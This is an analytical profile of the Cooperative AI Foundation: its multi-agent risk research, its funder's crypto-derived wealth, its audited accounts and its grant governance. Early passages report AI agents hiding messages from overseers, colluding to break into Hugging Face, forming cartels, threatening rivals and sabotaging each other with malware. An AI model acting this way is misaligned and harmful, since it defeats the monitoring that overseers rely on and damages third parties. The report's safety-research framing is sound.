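In its 2024 strategy, CAIF also put more emphasis on risks. It argued that AI systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still cause harm when they interact, and that only a tiny fraction of AI research dealt with such interactions. It still argued that AI assistants might help people manage competing values and too much information, and might eventually help with problems as large as climate change.

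*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* followed in February 2025 as CAIF's first technical report. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led its 44 authors. The report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of CAIF, its trustees or its funders, so it is better evidence of what CAIF thought worth studying than of official policy.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds. One is miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing and still fail to achieve it. In one experiment, they trained an AI model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, under which drivers move to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

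They define conflict as any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. A Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 is a conflict by this definition. Successful extortion is not, because every alternative to the 4–6 split in the threat game leaves someone worse off. Their discussion of conflict still covers extortion, even though the definition excludes it.

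Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want. It is a concern partly because several methods of keeping AI safe use one system to check another, and these would fail if the two colluded. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

They then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another needs to know, like the seller of a used car.
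- Network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures, where training or competition rewards bad behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics, where agents react to one another in a runaway loop. Trading programs contributed to such a loop in May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
- Commitment and trust, which includes both promises that nobody believes and threats that everybody does.
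- Emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has, as termites do when they build a mound.
- Multi-agent security, which covers attacks that use many agents or exploit the links between them.

Hammond and colleagues say that, unlike earlier work on cooperative AI, they cover undesirable cooperation and focus on how failures happen rather than on the abilities needed to prevent them. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Dafoe and colleagues devoted a chapter to collusion and coercion, but the emphasis did change. The 2020 paper is mostly about abilities worth building, while Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems.

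The neglectedness test may be one reason for the shift, though CAIF has not said so. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents can pursue more effectively. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their agents work well together, so a charity's money probably adds more where the companies' incentives are weaker.

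In early 2025 some of this was still speculative, and emergent agency was the only risk factor for which Hammond and colleagues had no case study. By August 2026, William Anderson, a research strategist at CAIF, had discussed a newer case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). OpenAI agents had coordinated through unintended channels to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson wrote that the agents spurred each other on and shared exploits. The evidence suggests that the group made the individual agents' failures worse, but he called his claims somewhat speculative because OpenAI had switched off some monitoring for the tests and outside investigations were still under way.

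Anderson's most useful point for CAIF's mission is that training against one failure can bring on another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to the group. When Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist hostile agents, they formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting instructions about which programming language to use in a shared project escalated to sabotaging each other with self-replicating malware. An AI company can't solve this problem just by making agents more or less cooperative, and Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to strike the balance.

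A week later CAIF published a memo on governance, which grew out of a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American research group. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), it recommends standard identities for AI agents, tests of how they behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. The identities would also enable the reputation systems that Hammond and colleagues favour. The other recommendations are closer to the second legal object, on safe use and regulation, than to a search for cooperative skills.

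### Whether the mission changed

CAIF's mission sentence has hardly changed since 2021. In 2024 CAIF wrote of supporting "research and practice", but its 2026 notice for a chief executive returned to mentioning only research. Concern about harm was already present in the 2020 paper, in the differential progress seminar of March 2022, and in the legal objects by the end of that year.

CAIF also still pursues the benefits of cooperative AI. In the summer of 2026 its blog carried posts on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf and on AI for democracy. None of its seven seminar talks in 2022 had a title that named a harm, while three of the fifteen from June 2025 to November 2026 did, mentioning risks, collusion, and deception and coercion. Titles are a crude measure, but they suggest that CAIF added work on risk without dropping its other work.

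Even so, more has changed than the presentation. A funder that wants to control cooperation, not just encourage it, pays for ways to detect and sometimes prevent it as well as ways to make agents better partners. CAIF's own researchers now treat detecting pricing programs that collude as one of their central subjects. The mission sentence covers this work because "the benefit of all" was always broad enough, but the definition of cooperative intelligence that CAIF wrote in its first years and still displays does not.

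In Fernández Ashman's September 2026 notice on the new chief executive, Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, spoke of AI that achieves cooperation "with and for humans". The word "for" partly fills a gap in the official definition by specifying that cooperation should benefit people, since programs that form a cartel to set petrol prices cooperate very well without benefiting the people who buy the petrol.

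## Where the money comes from

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that has since changed its name twice, promised the $15 million. In a short statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2021 web page, the nonprofit confirmed the sum, endorsed the foundation's mission and said it worked on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". It did not explain why it had chosen cooperation research or how many years it would take to pay.

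### The funder's names and people

The nonprofit was founded in 2019 and took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time.

The date of the second change, to Macroscopic Ventures, is less certain. It probably came between December 2023, when the wiki still used "Polaris", and July 2025, when Hadfield signed CAIF's 2024 accounts, by which time CAIF had switched to "Macroscopic". The wiki's entry on the Cooperative AI Foundation treats the 2021 donor and Macroscopic as the same organisation, and CAIF's website now credits Macroscopic with the $15 million.

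The funder is an association under Swiss law, based in Basel. The Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021) lists four board members: Ruairi Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. Donnelly co-founded the funder and was its president when he joined CAIF's first board. Althaus co-wrote a 2020 essay on reducing long-term risks from malevolent people, which is now one of the funder's main subjects. The board may have changed since 2021. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit-jobs website Idealist, the funder describes itself as a fast-growing team of 14.

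### Why it would pay for cooperation research

The funder's purposes in 2021 included research on artificial intelligence, game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), ethics, and peace and conflict, according to a machine-written summary of its entry in a Swiss company directory, business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021). Cooperative AI draws on all of these subjects, so CAIF was an obvious fit, though the list doesn't show which of them mattered most to the funder.

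Macroscopic's present aims are more specific. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists three: reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The entry gives cooperative AI as an example of how to reduce the risks from conflict. Macroscopic's Idealist profile also lists animal welfare as a cause and says the organization wants "a future guided by reason and compassion".

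Conflict is probably relevant to CAIF's work because governments and companies may come to rely on AI systems to bargain for them, and a threat that fails can do great harm, as in the threat game described earlier. People who make threats tend to aim them at what the target values most, so if the target cares about human welfare, carrying out the threat would probably mean hurting people. A funder concerned with the quality of life of future generations would therefore want researchers to learn how to prevent such failures before AI systems take over important negotiations.

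This reasoning strongly supports CAIF's work on commitments, threats and trust between AI agents, and gives weaker support to its work on how AI could help democracies deliberate. It also gives the funder a reason to care about differential progress, since better bargaining skills would do little to reduce conflict if they also made threats more effective. Jesse Clifton, who argued for differential progress in CAIF's 2022 seminar, is now Macroscopic's grantmaking officer, according to CAIF. His job suggests that the funder takes the idea seriously, though his 2022 views are not necessarily its policy.

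It is harder to establish how much weight the funder gives to preventing severe suffering. The funder did not mention suffering in its 2021 statement, and the wiki's 2026 entry does not list preventing it as a separate aim. People often take up animal welfare and AI welfare because they worry about very large-scale suffering. Macroscopic's choice of causes is therefore consistent with making the prevention of severe suffering a high priority, but doesn't prove it.

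The funder also supports cooperation research directly. In September 2021 it promised Carnegie Mellon University $3 million to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under Vincent Conitzer, one of CAIF's advisers. CAIF's $500,000 award to Carnegie Mellon apparently went to the same lab. If so, the funder promised the lab six times as much as CAIF awarded it, which makes it harder to argue that the lab's work depended on CAIF's help.

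CAIF is now a fairly small part of what Macroscopic does. Macroscopic granted about $30 million in 2025, ten times the instalment it provided for CAIF in 2024. It has funded a New York University programme on minds, ethics and policy, and the Institute for Law and AI. It also worked with another funder on Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. That call offered around $10 million, with applications due by 23 October 2026.

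### Where the funder got its own wealth

Much of the funder's money came from a cryptocurrency. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange opened in 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 how that job had enriched the nonprofit. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised the article in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*.

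FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each, weeks before the public could buy it at an opening price of $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, and at his request FTX sent the 11.2 million tokens to the nonprofit. They were worth about $11.2 million at the opening price. The nonprofit made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

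The total gain is less clear. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, which relays the Journal's reporting, puts it at $150 million and says the tokens sold for $1. Those two numbers cannot both be right, because 11.2 million tokens would have had to sell for an average of more than $13 each to bring in $150 million. Either the nonprofit sold many of them later at much higher prices, or the total includes other gains. The Journal also reported that the tokens accounted for most of Polaris's wealth, according to CryptoPotato, another trade site. That claim came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, so it is weaker evidence than the details the Journal took from the nonprofit's financial statements.

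Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, published by Halperin's law firm, Mintz, quotes him as saying that the tokens "were not FTX's funds" but were Donnelly's unpaid wages. The distinction matters because bankruptcy administrators can sometimes reclaim a failed company's gifts, but usually have a weaker case for reclaiming pay that an employee had earned. The nonprofit recorded the tokens as a grant, which is compatible with Halperin's account because an employee can ask an employer to send part of his pay to a charity.

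FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its customers could no longer withdraw their money. Polaris had about $30 million in an account there, according to CryptoSlate, and was trying to get it back in 2023. On the same figures, that was a fifth of what Polaris had gained from the tokens. The collapse evidently didn't end Polaris's support for CAIF, which was still receiving instalments in 2024.

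Past versions of the EA Forum wiki give a rough idea of how the funder's total wealth changed:

| Date | Approximate wealth | The $15 million pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | 33 per cent |
| May 2021 | $350 million | 4 per cent |
| September 2021 | $550 million | 3 per cent |
| July 2022 | $200 million | 8 per cent |

These figures come from a volunteer-edited wiki, and in 2021 most of the wealth was in assets that the funder could not quickly sell. If the figures are even roughly right, the funder made its pledge to CAIF during an extraordinary boom, when a sum that would have been a third of its wealth a few months earlier had become a modest commitment. The fall to $200 million came before FTX collapsed, so the bankruptcy can't have caused it.

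Having assets that were hard to sell would have been a practical reason for the funder to promise CAIF money in instalments instead of giving it an endowment, though the funder did not say this was why.

The funder's wealth does not come only from cryptocurrency. According to the wiki's 2026 entry, it also invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B, two early rounds in which the AI company sold shares, though the entry doesn't give the size of the stake. In its Idealist profile, Macroscopic says it puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments and expects to spend significantly more in future. It could not keep that up for long with $200 million, so its wealth has presumably grown since 2022, and the Anthropic shares are a likely cause. If so, tokens probably made CAIF's original pledge possible, but future grants may depend partly on how well Anthropic does.

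### Relying on one donor

CAIF has relied almost entirely on one funder, Macroscopic. At 2024 exchange rates, Macroscopic's $3.0 million instalment was worth nearly as much as CAIF's total income for the year.

The clearest sign of money from other sources is the joint research call of June 2026, which Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the money as funding for researchers worldwide. The call shows that CAIF can attract partners for a particular programme, but not that any of them has agreed to pay for its staff or its other grants.

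A charity with a single large donor can spend less time raising money. A commitment lasting several years, like the four-year one CAIF has from Macroscopic, also makes planning easier than a series of small annual appeals. But the charity is exposed to anything that happens to that donor, including a fall in the value of its investments or a change in its interests, and may have little warning of either.

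Donations can fall even when the donor is rich and supportive. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, received about 45 per cent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American donor. In EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the fund's managers said they were trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Because they were unsure how much money they would have, they had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants they would otherwise have made. Open Philanthropy was matching small donors' gifts two to one to help with the change. CAIF depends on its main donor for a much larger share of its income, so similar uncertainty would probably force it to make deeper cuts.

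A donor can also fail outright. FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had made large grants to effective altruism groups, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. When the exchange collapsed, the fund's leaders resigned and the status of all its grants became unclear, as Fortune (2022) reported. Organisations that had hired people or signed leases because they had been promised grants had to find the money elsewhere.

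Commitments that last for years are the most awkward for CAIF. It announced 14 new doctoral fellows for 2026, and a doctorate usually takes three years or more. If CAIF promises to support a student throughout, it must either keep enough in reserve to cover the later years or trust that the next instalments will arrive. Holding more in reserve protects the student but leaves less for new grants. A second major donor would ease this problem if its money didn't depend on the same investments as Macroscopic's.

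## What the audited accounts show about the 15 million dollars

By the end of 2024, CAIF had recorded about $9 million in grant income, or roughly 60 per cent of the $15 million its funder promised in 2021. It had awarded 43 per cent of its total income to researchers and other recipients, spent 19 per cent on its own staff, events and running costs, and kept the remaining 38 per cent. None of the money was an endowment.

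### Why the money is not an endowment

People still call CAIF's money an "endowment". *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a volunteer-edited wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum last updated in March 2025, calls the $15 million a "grant" and, in the next sentence, "this endowment". CAIF has also used the word on its website. The funder did not use it in the original announcement, writing only that it had "committed" the sum.

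British charities must report endowed capital separately from money they are free to spend, so a $15 million endowment would have appeared in CAIF's accounts as an endowment fund of about £11 million, with returns coming in each year. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows no endowment income, and it lists investment income of only £4 for the second half of 2022, £924 for 2023 and nothing for 2024.

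Those entries start in July 2022, but CAIF's accounts for the second half of that year also rule out an earlier gift of capital. They show that on 30 June 2022, nearly fourteen months after the announcement, CAIF had £128,175 in the bank and no investments. The funder may have set the $15 million aside and invested it, but if so, the capital and any gains or losses still belonged to the funder until it paid CAIF.

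CAIF also hasn't tried to fund itself from returns on the money it has received. It reported keeping its cash out of interest-bearing accounts in 2023 and 2024, without explaining why. Its bank balance was £3,605,905 at the start of 2024 and £3,964,133 at the end. At 4 per cent interest, the average of the two would have earned about £151,000 in the year, slightly more than CAIF's 2023 grant to the University of Bonn.

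### The figures by period

The figures below come from CAIF's trustees' reports and accounts. The accounts to December 2022 cover the first two periods, and the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* and its 2024 successor cover the others.

| Period | Income from grants | In dollars (rate per pound) | Total spending | Of which grants made | Reserves at the end |
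|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2022 | £413,991 | $0.55m (1.33) | £292,021 | £241,779 | £126,704 |
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | $2.93m (1.21) | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | $2.42m (1.24) | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,360,012 | $3.00m (1.27) | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 |
| Total | £7,146,351 | $8.90m | £4,460,674 | £3,094,344 | |

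The 2024 rate is implied by CAIF's report, which gives that year's grant from the funder as $3.0 million. The others are approximate market rates. Using 1.27 throughout would raise the total to $9.1 million, so the choice of rates barely affects the comparison with $15 million.

The accounts also add up exactly across the periods. CAIF had another £35,220 of income over the three and a half years, mostly payments towards its events. The grants plus this income, minus all spending, come to £2,720,897, which matches the reserves at the end of 2024.

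In its 2023 report, CAIF attributed all of that year's grant income to the funder. The income tables for the two earlier periods label the money only as "Grants". The funder probably gave all of that too, but if another donor contributed, the funder had paid less than $8.9 million of the pledge.

The table stops at December 2024, although CAIF has since filed its accounts for 2025. CAIF kept making grants in 2025. In July of that year, it said on its grants page that it had yet to publish the details of four awards.

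### The short year in the register

The Charity Commission's column for 2022 covers only six months because CAIF changed its year-end. CAIF notified Companies House of the change on 18 April 2023, more than three months after the period had ended on 31 December 2022.

Anyone who reads the column as a full year will conclude that CAIF took in £2.42 million in 2022 and spent under 4 per cent of it. Spending will also appear to rise about 26-fold in 2023, although the monthly rate rose only about 13-fold. The Commission's figures omit the preceding year, to June 2022, because CAIF was not yet a registered charity, so their total leaves out £292,021 of spending, most of it on grants.

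CAIF started slowly. It spent £383,530 in its first eighteen months and made nearly all of that period's grants in the first twelve months.

### Income that had not arrived

At the end of 2022, CAIF had £201,436 in cash and £2,263,433 under "prepayments and accrued income", a heading that covers bills paid early and income earned but not yet received. Six months earlier, the figure under that heading was £267. The increase must be almost entirely grant money that CAIF was still waiting for, so only about £160,000 of the period's £2.42 million in grant income had reached it.

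This is normal accounting. Under CAIF's policy, income counts once CAIF is entitled to it, will probably receive it and can measure it, so cash and income can fall in different years. The overdue money arrived in 2023 along with that year's grant, so CAIF took in about £4.2 million in cash that year but reported income of £1.97 million. Its bank balance rose by £3.4 million, even though it recorded a deficit of £374,531.

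### Grants that CAIF had not yet paid

CAIF's spending figures also include grants it has promised but not yet paid. It records a grant as spending in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions that the recipient has yet to meet. For example, a $213,707 grant to Harvard runs from 2024 to 2027, but the whole amount (£169,401) is in the 2024 accounts.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts include £54,544 for MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a donation of $68,294 from CAIF, dated 27 January 2025. The two sums match at about $1.25 to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the end of 2024, so this is almost certainly one grant that CAIF counted in 2024 and paid in 2025.

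CAIF's total "accruals and deferred income", mainly bills it has yet to pay, rose from £5,400 at the end of 2022 to £1,525,436 at the end of 2023, then fell to £1,259,245 at the end of 2024. If nearly all of this was unpaid grants, CAIF paid out only about £290,000 of the £1.81 million in grants it recorded for 2023, and then about £1.29 million in 2024. The grants it recorded fell by 43 per cent between those two years, but the money reaching recipients would have more than quadrupled.

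On the same assumption, recipients had received about £1.84 million ($2.3 million) by the end of 2024, or about 15 per cent of the sum announced in 2021. This estimate would be too low if part of the line were income that the funder had paid early, which the heading also covers. Unpaid grants are more likely, because CAIF had just made several large multi-year awards.

CAIF doesn't seem to record the full amount of every award as spending in a single year. Its grants list dates the $500,000 award to Carnegie Mellon from 2021 to 2025. But the accounts show less than that for all grants combined in the year to June 2022, and a further £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon in 2023. The later part of the award may have been conditional.

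CAIF recorded an expense of £278,142 for doctoral fellowships in 2024, when it offered full funding to eight students. That is about £35,000 each, which looks more like the cost of one year than of a whole doctorate. If CAIF expects to support these students for longer, some of the cost will fall in later years and isn't among the liabilities in the 2024 accounts.

### Dollars in, pounds on paper

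CAIF's funder and many of its grantees use dollars, but CAIF reports in pounds. It recorded an exchange-rate loss of £75,637 in 2023 and a gain of £38,918 in 2024.

Both amounts are in the line for support costs, which fell from £178,909 to £19,806 between the two years. Most of that fall, £114,555, came from the swing in exchange rates rather than from savings on administration. Most of the rest came from legal and professional fees, which dropped from £49,818 to £749. Over the same year, staff costs more than doubled and event costs rose by 69 per cent.

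### The four-year commitment

CAIF's reports for 2023 and 2024 describe the funder's promise differently from the 2021 announcement. In the 2023 report, CAIF wrote that it had secured £1,948,409 as that year's instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. In the 2024 report, it put the commitment at $11.4 million. These are almost certainly the same commitment, because £8.95 million was worth $11.4 million at the exchange rate of late 2023.

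Neither report explains how the $11.4 million relates to the $15 million, or when the four years began. The accounts do show that the 2023 tranche was either the first of the four or came after a first tranche in late 2022, when CAIF became a registered charity and recorded its first large grant.

| | First tranche in late 2022 | First tranche in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants before the four years | $0.55m | $3.48m |
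| Tranches recorded by the end of 2024 | $8.35m | $5.42m |
| Tranches still to come | $3.05m | $5.98m |
| Year of the last tranche | 2025 | 2026 |
| Total since 2021, once complete | $11.95m | $14.88m |

The total supports a start in 2023, because it then comes very close to $15 million. On that reading, the $11.4 million would be what was left of the original pledge after CAIF's first eighteen months, and the funder would be paying what it promised.

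A start in late 2022 leaves about $3 million unexplained. The funder separately promised $3 million to Carnegie Mellon in September 2021 for a laboratory in the same field, and if it counted that gift towards the $15 million, a late 2022 start would also fit the figures. There's no direct evidence that it did, so a start in 2023 is the simpler explanation, but the figures alone don't rule out late 2022.

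The size of the commitment is also less well supported than the income, because it appears only in the trustees' part of each report, which the auditor does not vouch for. The tranches are in the audited figures.

CAIF had good reason to expect the later tranches, but its accounts did not yet treat the money as its own. Its policy would have required it to record the whole $11.4 million as soon as it was entitled to it. Instead, it recorded one tranche at a time, and at the end of 2024 everything it was owed or had paid in advance came to just £41,388. That suggests the funder had tied each tranche to a particular year or condition.

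### Reserves and the years after the commitment

CAIF ended 2024 with reserves of £2,720,897. Its policy is to hold at least three months of general operating costs, which it put at about £150,000, so its reserves were about eighteen times the minimum. The trustees described the reserves as "way in excess" of the policy.

The minimum is low because it covers only three months of running costs and leaves out grants, which are most of what CAIF spends. A year earlier, CAIF had put the same three months at only £25,000, although its staff alone cost more than £41,000 a quarter in 2023. The 2024 figure is much more realistic, because everything except grants cost about £176,000 a quarter that year.

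A better test is how long CAIF could operate without new income. Its reserves are available for future work because they already exclude grants it has recorded but not paid. They would have covered nineteen months of spending at the 2024 rate, or fourteen months at the higher 2023 rate, which is sensible for a charity that relies on one donor.

It may also be partly accidental, because CAIF received too few proposals it wanted to fund in 2024. In its 2023 report, CAIF expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research funding the following year, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals". It recorded £1.03 million in grants of all kinds, and funded three of just over 350 applications to its main programme. The gap of about £540,000 accounts for most of the year's £636,290 surplus.

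CAIF's costs have risen since then. In 2024 it spent £381,545 on six staff. At the same average, eleven would cost about £700,000 a year, plus the salary of the new chief executive, which CAIF advertised at £90,000 to £140,000. The same reserves would now run out sooner unless CAIF made fewer grants.

Whichever start date is right, the four-year commitment runs out by the end of 2026, within months of the chief executive's arrival. The trustees evidently expected this problem, since the Cooperative AI Foundation's job notice asked for someone who could broaden its sources of funding. When CAIF announced the appointment in September 2026, Fernández Ashman quoted the chair of the trustees as saying that it was time to "accelerate and scale" CAIF's work, but the announcement did not mention any new money for this.

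The joint research call of June 2026 doesn't fill the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) doesn't state its share of the cost in its announcement, so the call could bring money into CAIF's field or add to CAIF's own expenses. The funder may well renew its support, since it now gives away far more each year than CAIF costs to run. CAIF's accounts for 2026 should show whether a tranche arrived that year and how much money CAIF had left at the end of it, but they are not due until 30 September 2027.

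## Legal form, decision rules and executive leadership

CAIF has to publish detailed accounts because it is a charity. It began as a company on 30 June 2021 and had awarded about £240,000 in grants before the Charity Commission registered it as a charity on 12 December 2022. The trustees have since made more of the grant decisions themselves. In 2026 they also chose a single chief executive to lead the staff, which two directors had previously led jointly.

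### What charity status changed

British companies normally have to end their names in "Limited". Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists CAIF as using an exemption from this rule. The exemption is open to charities and to companies whose articles forbid dividends and require any leftover assets to go to a similar body. CAIF dropped "Ltd" in its second week, long before it registered as a charity, so it had presumably already ruled out private profit.

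According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the foundation's members amended its articles on 17 November 2022 by special resolution, which requires a three-quarters majority. It registered as a charity less than four weeks later.

Under English law, an organisation can be a charity before it registers if all its purposes are charitable and benefit the public. CAIF's original articles determine whether it met that test from the start. Registration removed any doubt about its charitable status.

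| | As a company only | As a registered charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Whatever the articles allow | Charitable ones, for the public benefit |
| Changing the purposes | Members vote | Members vote and the Charity Commission must consent |
| Oversight | Companies House, which mainly keeps records | The Charity Commission as well, which can open inquiries and remove trustees |
| Public accounts | A small company can leave out its income and spending | Full accounts with a trustees' report |
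| Audit | Not required for a small company | Required at CAIF's level of income |

In its 2023 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) noted that company law exempted it from an audit but the Charities Act 2011 did not. That year's audit cost £5,670. If CAIF had remained an ordinary small company, outsiders might never have learned how much it paid each university.

The Charity Commission lists CAIF as not recognised for Gift Aid, the scheme that lets British charities reclaim 25p in tax for each pound a British taxpayer gives. This costs CAIF little while a Swiss association provides nearly all its money, but it would matter if CAIF extended its search for new donors to individuals.

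CAIF has also described its own constitution carelessly. In its 2023 report it wrote that it was set up by a trust deed, though it is a company and trust deeds create trusts. A year later it corrected this to a memorandum of association, but left in a sentence about electing trustees "under the terms of the Trust deed", although the rules for appointing them are in the articles.

### The seventeen months before registration

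CAIF was small at first. In the year to June 2022 it had an average of two employees and spent £20,143 on them, so they can't both have worked full-time all year. Its list of talks shows seven seminars in 2022, all between January and May, including one by Hadfield on the foundations of cooperative intelligence.

CAIF's grants for that year totalled £241,779. Its profile on the job board Welcome to the Jungle names only Carnegie Mellon and Oxford as early recipients. A job board is a weak source, but the figures are consistent with it. If CAIF recorded the whole £166,370 Oxford grant in that year, £75,409 was left for Carnegie Mellon. Adding the £308,855 it recorded for Carnegie Mellon in 2023 gives £384,264, almost exactly the $500,000 award at $1.30 to the pound.

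CAIF apparently chose these recipients before it had a regular selection process. In its accounts to December 2022, it still listed its first grantmaking round as in progress and the seminars as on hold. The seminars didn't resume until June 2025.

### Who decides what

CAIF's scheme of delegation divides decisions between its trustees and staff. The trustees set the overall strategy, approve the main policies, appoint the executives and set their salaries, and decide on any spending above £200,000. The executives carry out the strategy, run CAIF from day to day and set the salaries of all other staff.

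Unlike other spending, grants first go through a Grantmaking Committee, which includes outside advisers and recommends which applications to approve. The trustees then decide on the larger grants and the executives on the smaller ones. CAIF put the threshold at £200,000 in its 2023 report, the same as for other spending, and at £50,000 in its 2024 report.

The table applies both rules to the institutions that received more than £10,000 in 2024. The last of them, PIBBSS, runs a research fellowship.

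| Recipient | Grant | Who decides under the £200,000 rule | Who decides under the £50,000 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | £276,001 | Trustees | Trustees |
| University of Washington | £233,416 | Trustees | Trustees |
| Harvard University | £169,401 | Executives | Trustees |
| MATS | £54,544 | Executives | Trustees |
| PIBBSS | £14,533 | Executives | Executives |

The trustees would have decided two of the three university grants under the old rule and all three under the new one. The difference is larger for 2023, when CAIF recorded grants to eight universities. All eight exceeded £50,000, but only those to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard exceeded £200,000. Cornell's fell short of £200,000 by less than £6,000. Under the lower threshold, the trustees would have decided 99 per cent of that year's grant money, up from 55 per cent.

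These tests of the rules don't show who actually approved each grant. The thresholds apply to the full proposed grant, but the accounts sometimes record only part of it. CAIF also hasn't said when it changed the threshold. The trustees approved the 2023 report in June 2024 and the 2024 report in July 2025, so the change probably came between those dates, and the executives may have approved the Harvard grant on their own.

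The limit for other spending stayed at £200,000, so CAIF's executives could commit £150,000 to an event without asking the trustees, but needed their approval for a £60,000 research grant. The trustees evidently wanted more say over grants.

### What the lower threshold gains and costs

The main gain is that the people legally responsible for CAIF now decide on most of the research it funds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* reports that the median grant up to then was close to £150,000, an amount two executives could have approved by themselves under the old rule. Many researchers in this small field know one another, so a second opinion from people who did not run the selection is useful.

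The main drawback is the demand on the trustees' time. They are unpaid, most have demanding jobs elsewhere, and judging a technical proposal properly takes hours. The workload was light in 2024, when the main programme made three grants. CAIF had also timed its grant rounds to fit board meetings, which limits the delay. But if CAIF makes many more grants, the trustees will have to spend much longer on them or start approving them without much scrutiny. They will also have to recuse themselves more often because of connections to applicants.

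A fixed threshold also produces some odd results. Each doctoral fellowship, at about £35,000, falls below it, although together the fellowships cost more than any university grant in 2024. Among the awards the Cooperative AI Foundation published in July 2025, the £74,344 for the Center on Long-Term Risk is clearly above the threshold. The 639,830 kronor for Uppsala was worth about £50,000, close enough to the threshold that the exchange rate on the day could have determined who approved it.

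The threshold lets trustees control what CAIF funds but not what it rejects. Almost all 2024 applications failed at earlier stages. A trustee who sees three good proposals can't tell whether screening eliminated a better one. But CAIF's rules let trustees read any application "if necessary", so they could check a sample of the rejections.

### The Grantmaking Committee

The committee's role changed at about the same time as the threshold. In 2024, CAIF's technical staff chose which applications went to outside reviewers, and the committee made the final recommendations to the trustees. Tilli, who then ran the grants programme, explained in CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* that the advisers were senior researchers who knew the field well, and that involving them was meant to avoid the bias that can arise when very few people make the decisions.

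This worked less well than CAIF had hoped. Advisers were sometimes unavailable and other researchers took their places, so the committee's membership changed from round to round. That made it hard to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for them. After feedback from the trustees, CAIF added another committee stage from the third of the year's four rounds onward. The committee could now overrule the internal reviewers on which proposals went forward. Each committee stage added about a week to the process.

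For 2025, CAIF made its own staff responsible for final recommendations. Advisers would still review the shortlist and the proposed decisions, and could make independent recommendations. Tilli argued that staff had more context and accountability, and expected the trustees to find the new process easier to govern. CAIF also cut its rounds from four a year to two and asked applicants for a short proposal first. Tilli thought this could reduce the effort spent on early screening by about 40 per cent, at the risk of rejecting a few promising ideas.

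The drawback is that a few employees now have more of the power that the committee existed to spread. The lower threshold partly offsets this because the trustees must approve most of the research grants staff recommend. CAIF hasn't said that it planned the two changes together.

In its 2024 report, which the trustees approved almost eight months after Tilli's post, CAIF still described the committee as the body that makes recommendations. If that description reflects how things worked in 2024, the £50,000 threshold was already in force by the end of that year. Otherwise, CAIF had not updated the description.

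The accountability argument also depends on staff staying long enough to learn from their decisions. Tilli has since moved to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's website now lists her as an affiliate. In late 2026, nobody on the foundation's team list had "grants" in their job title.

### The executives

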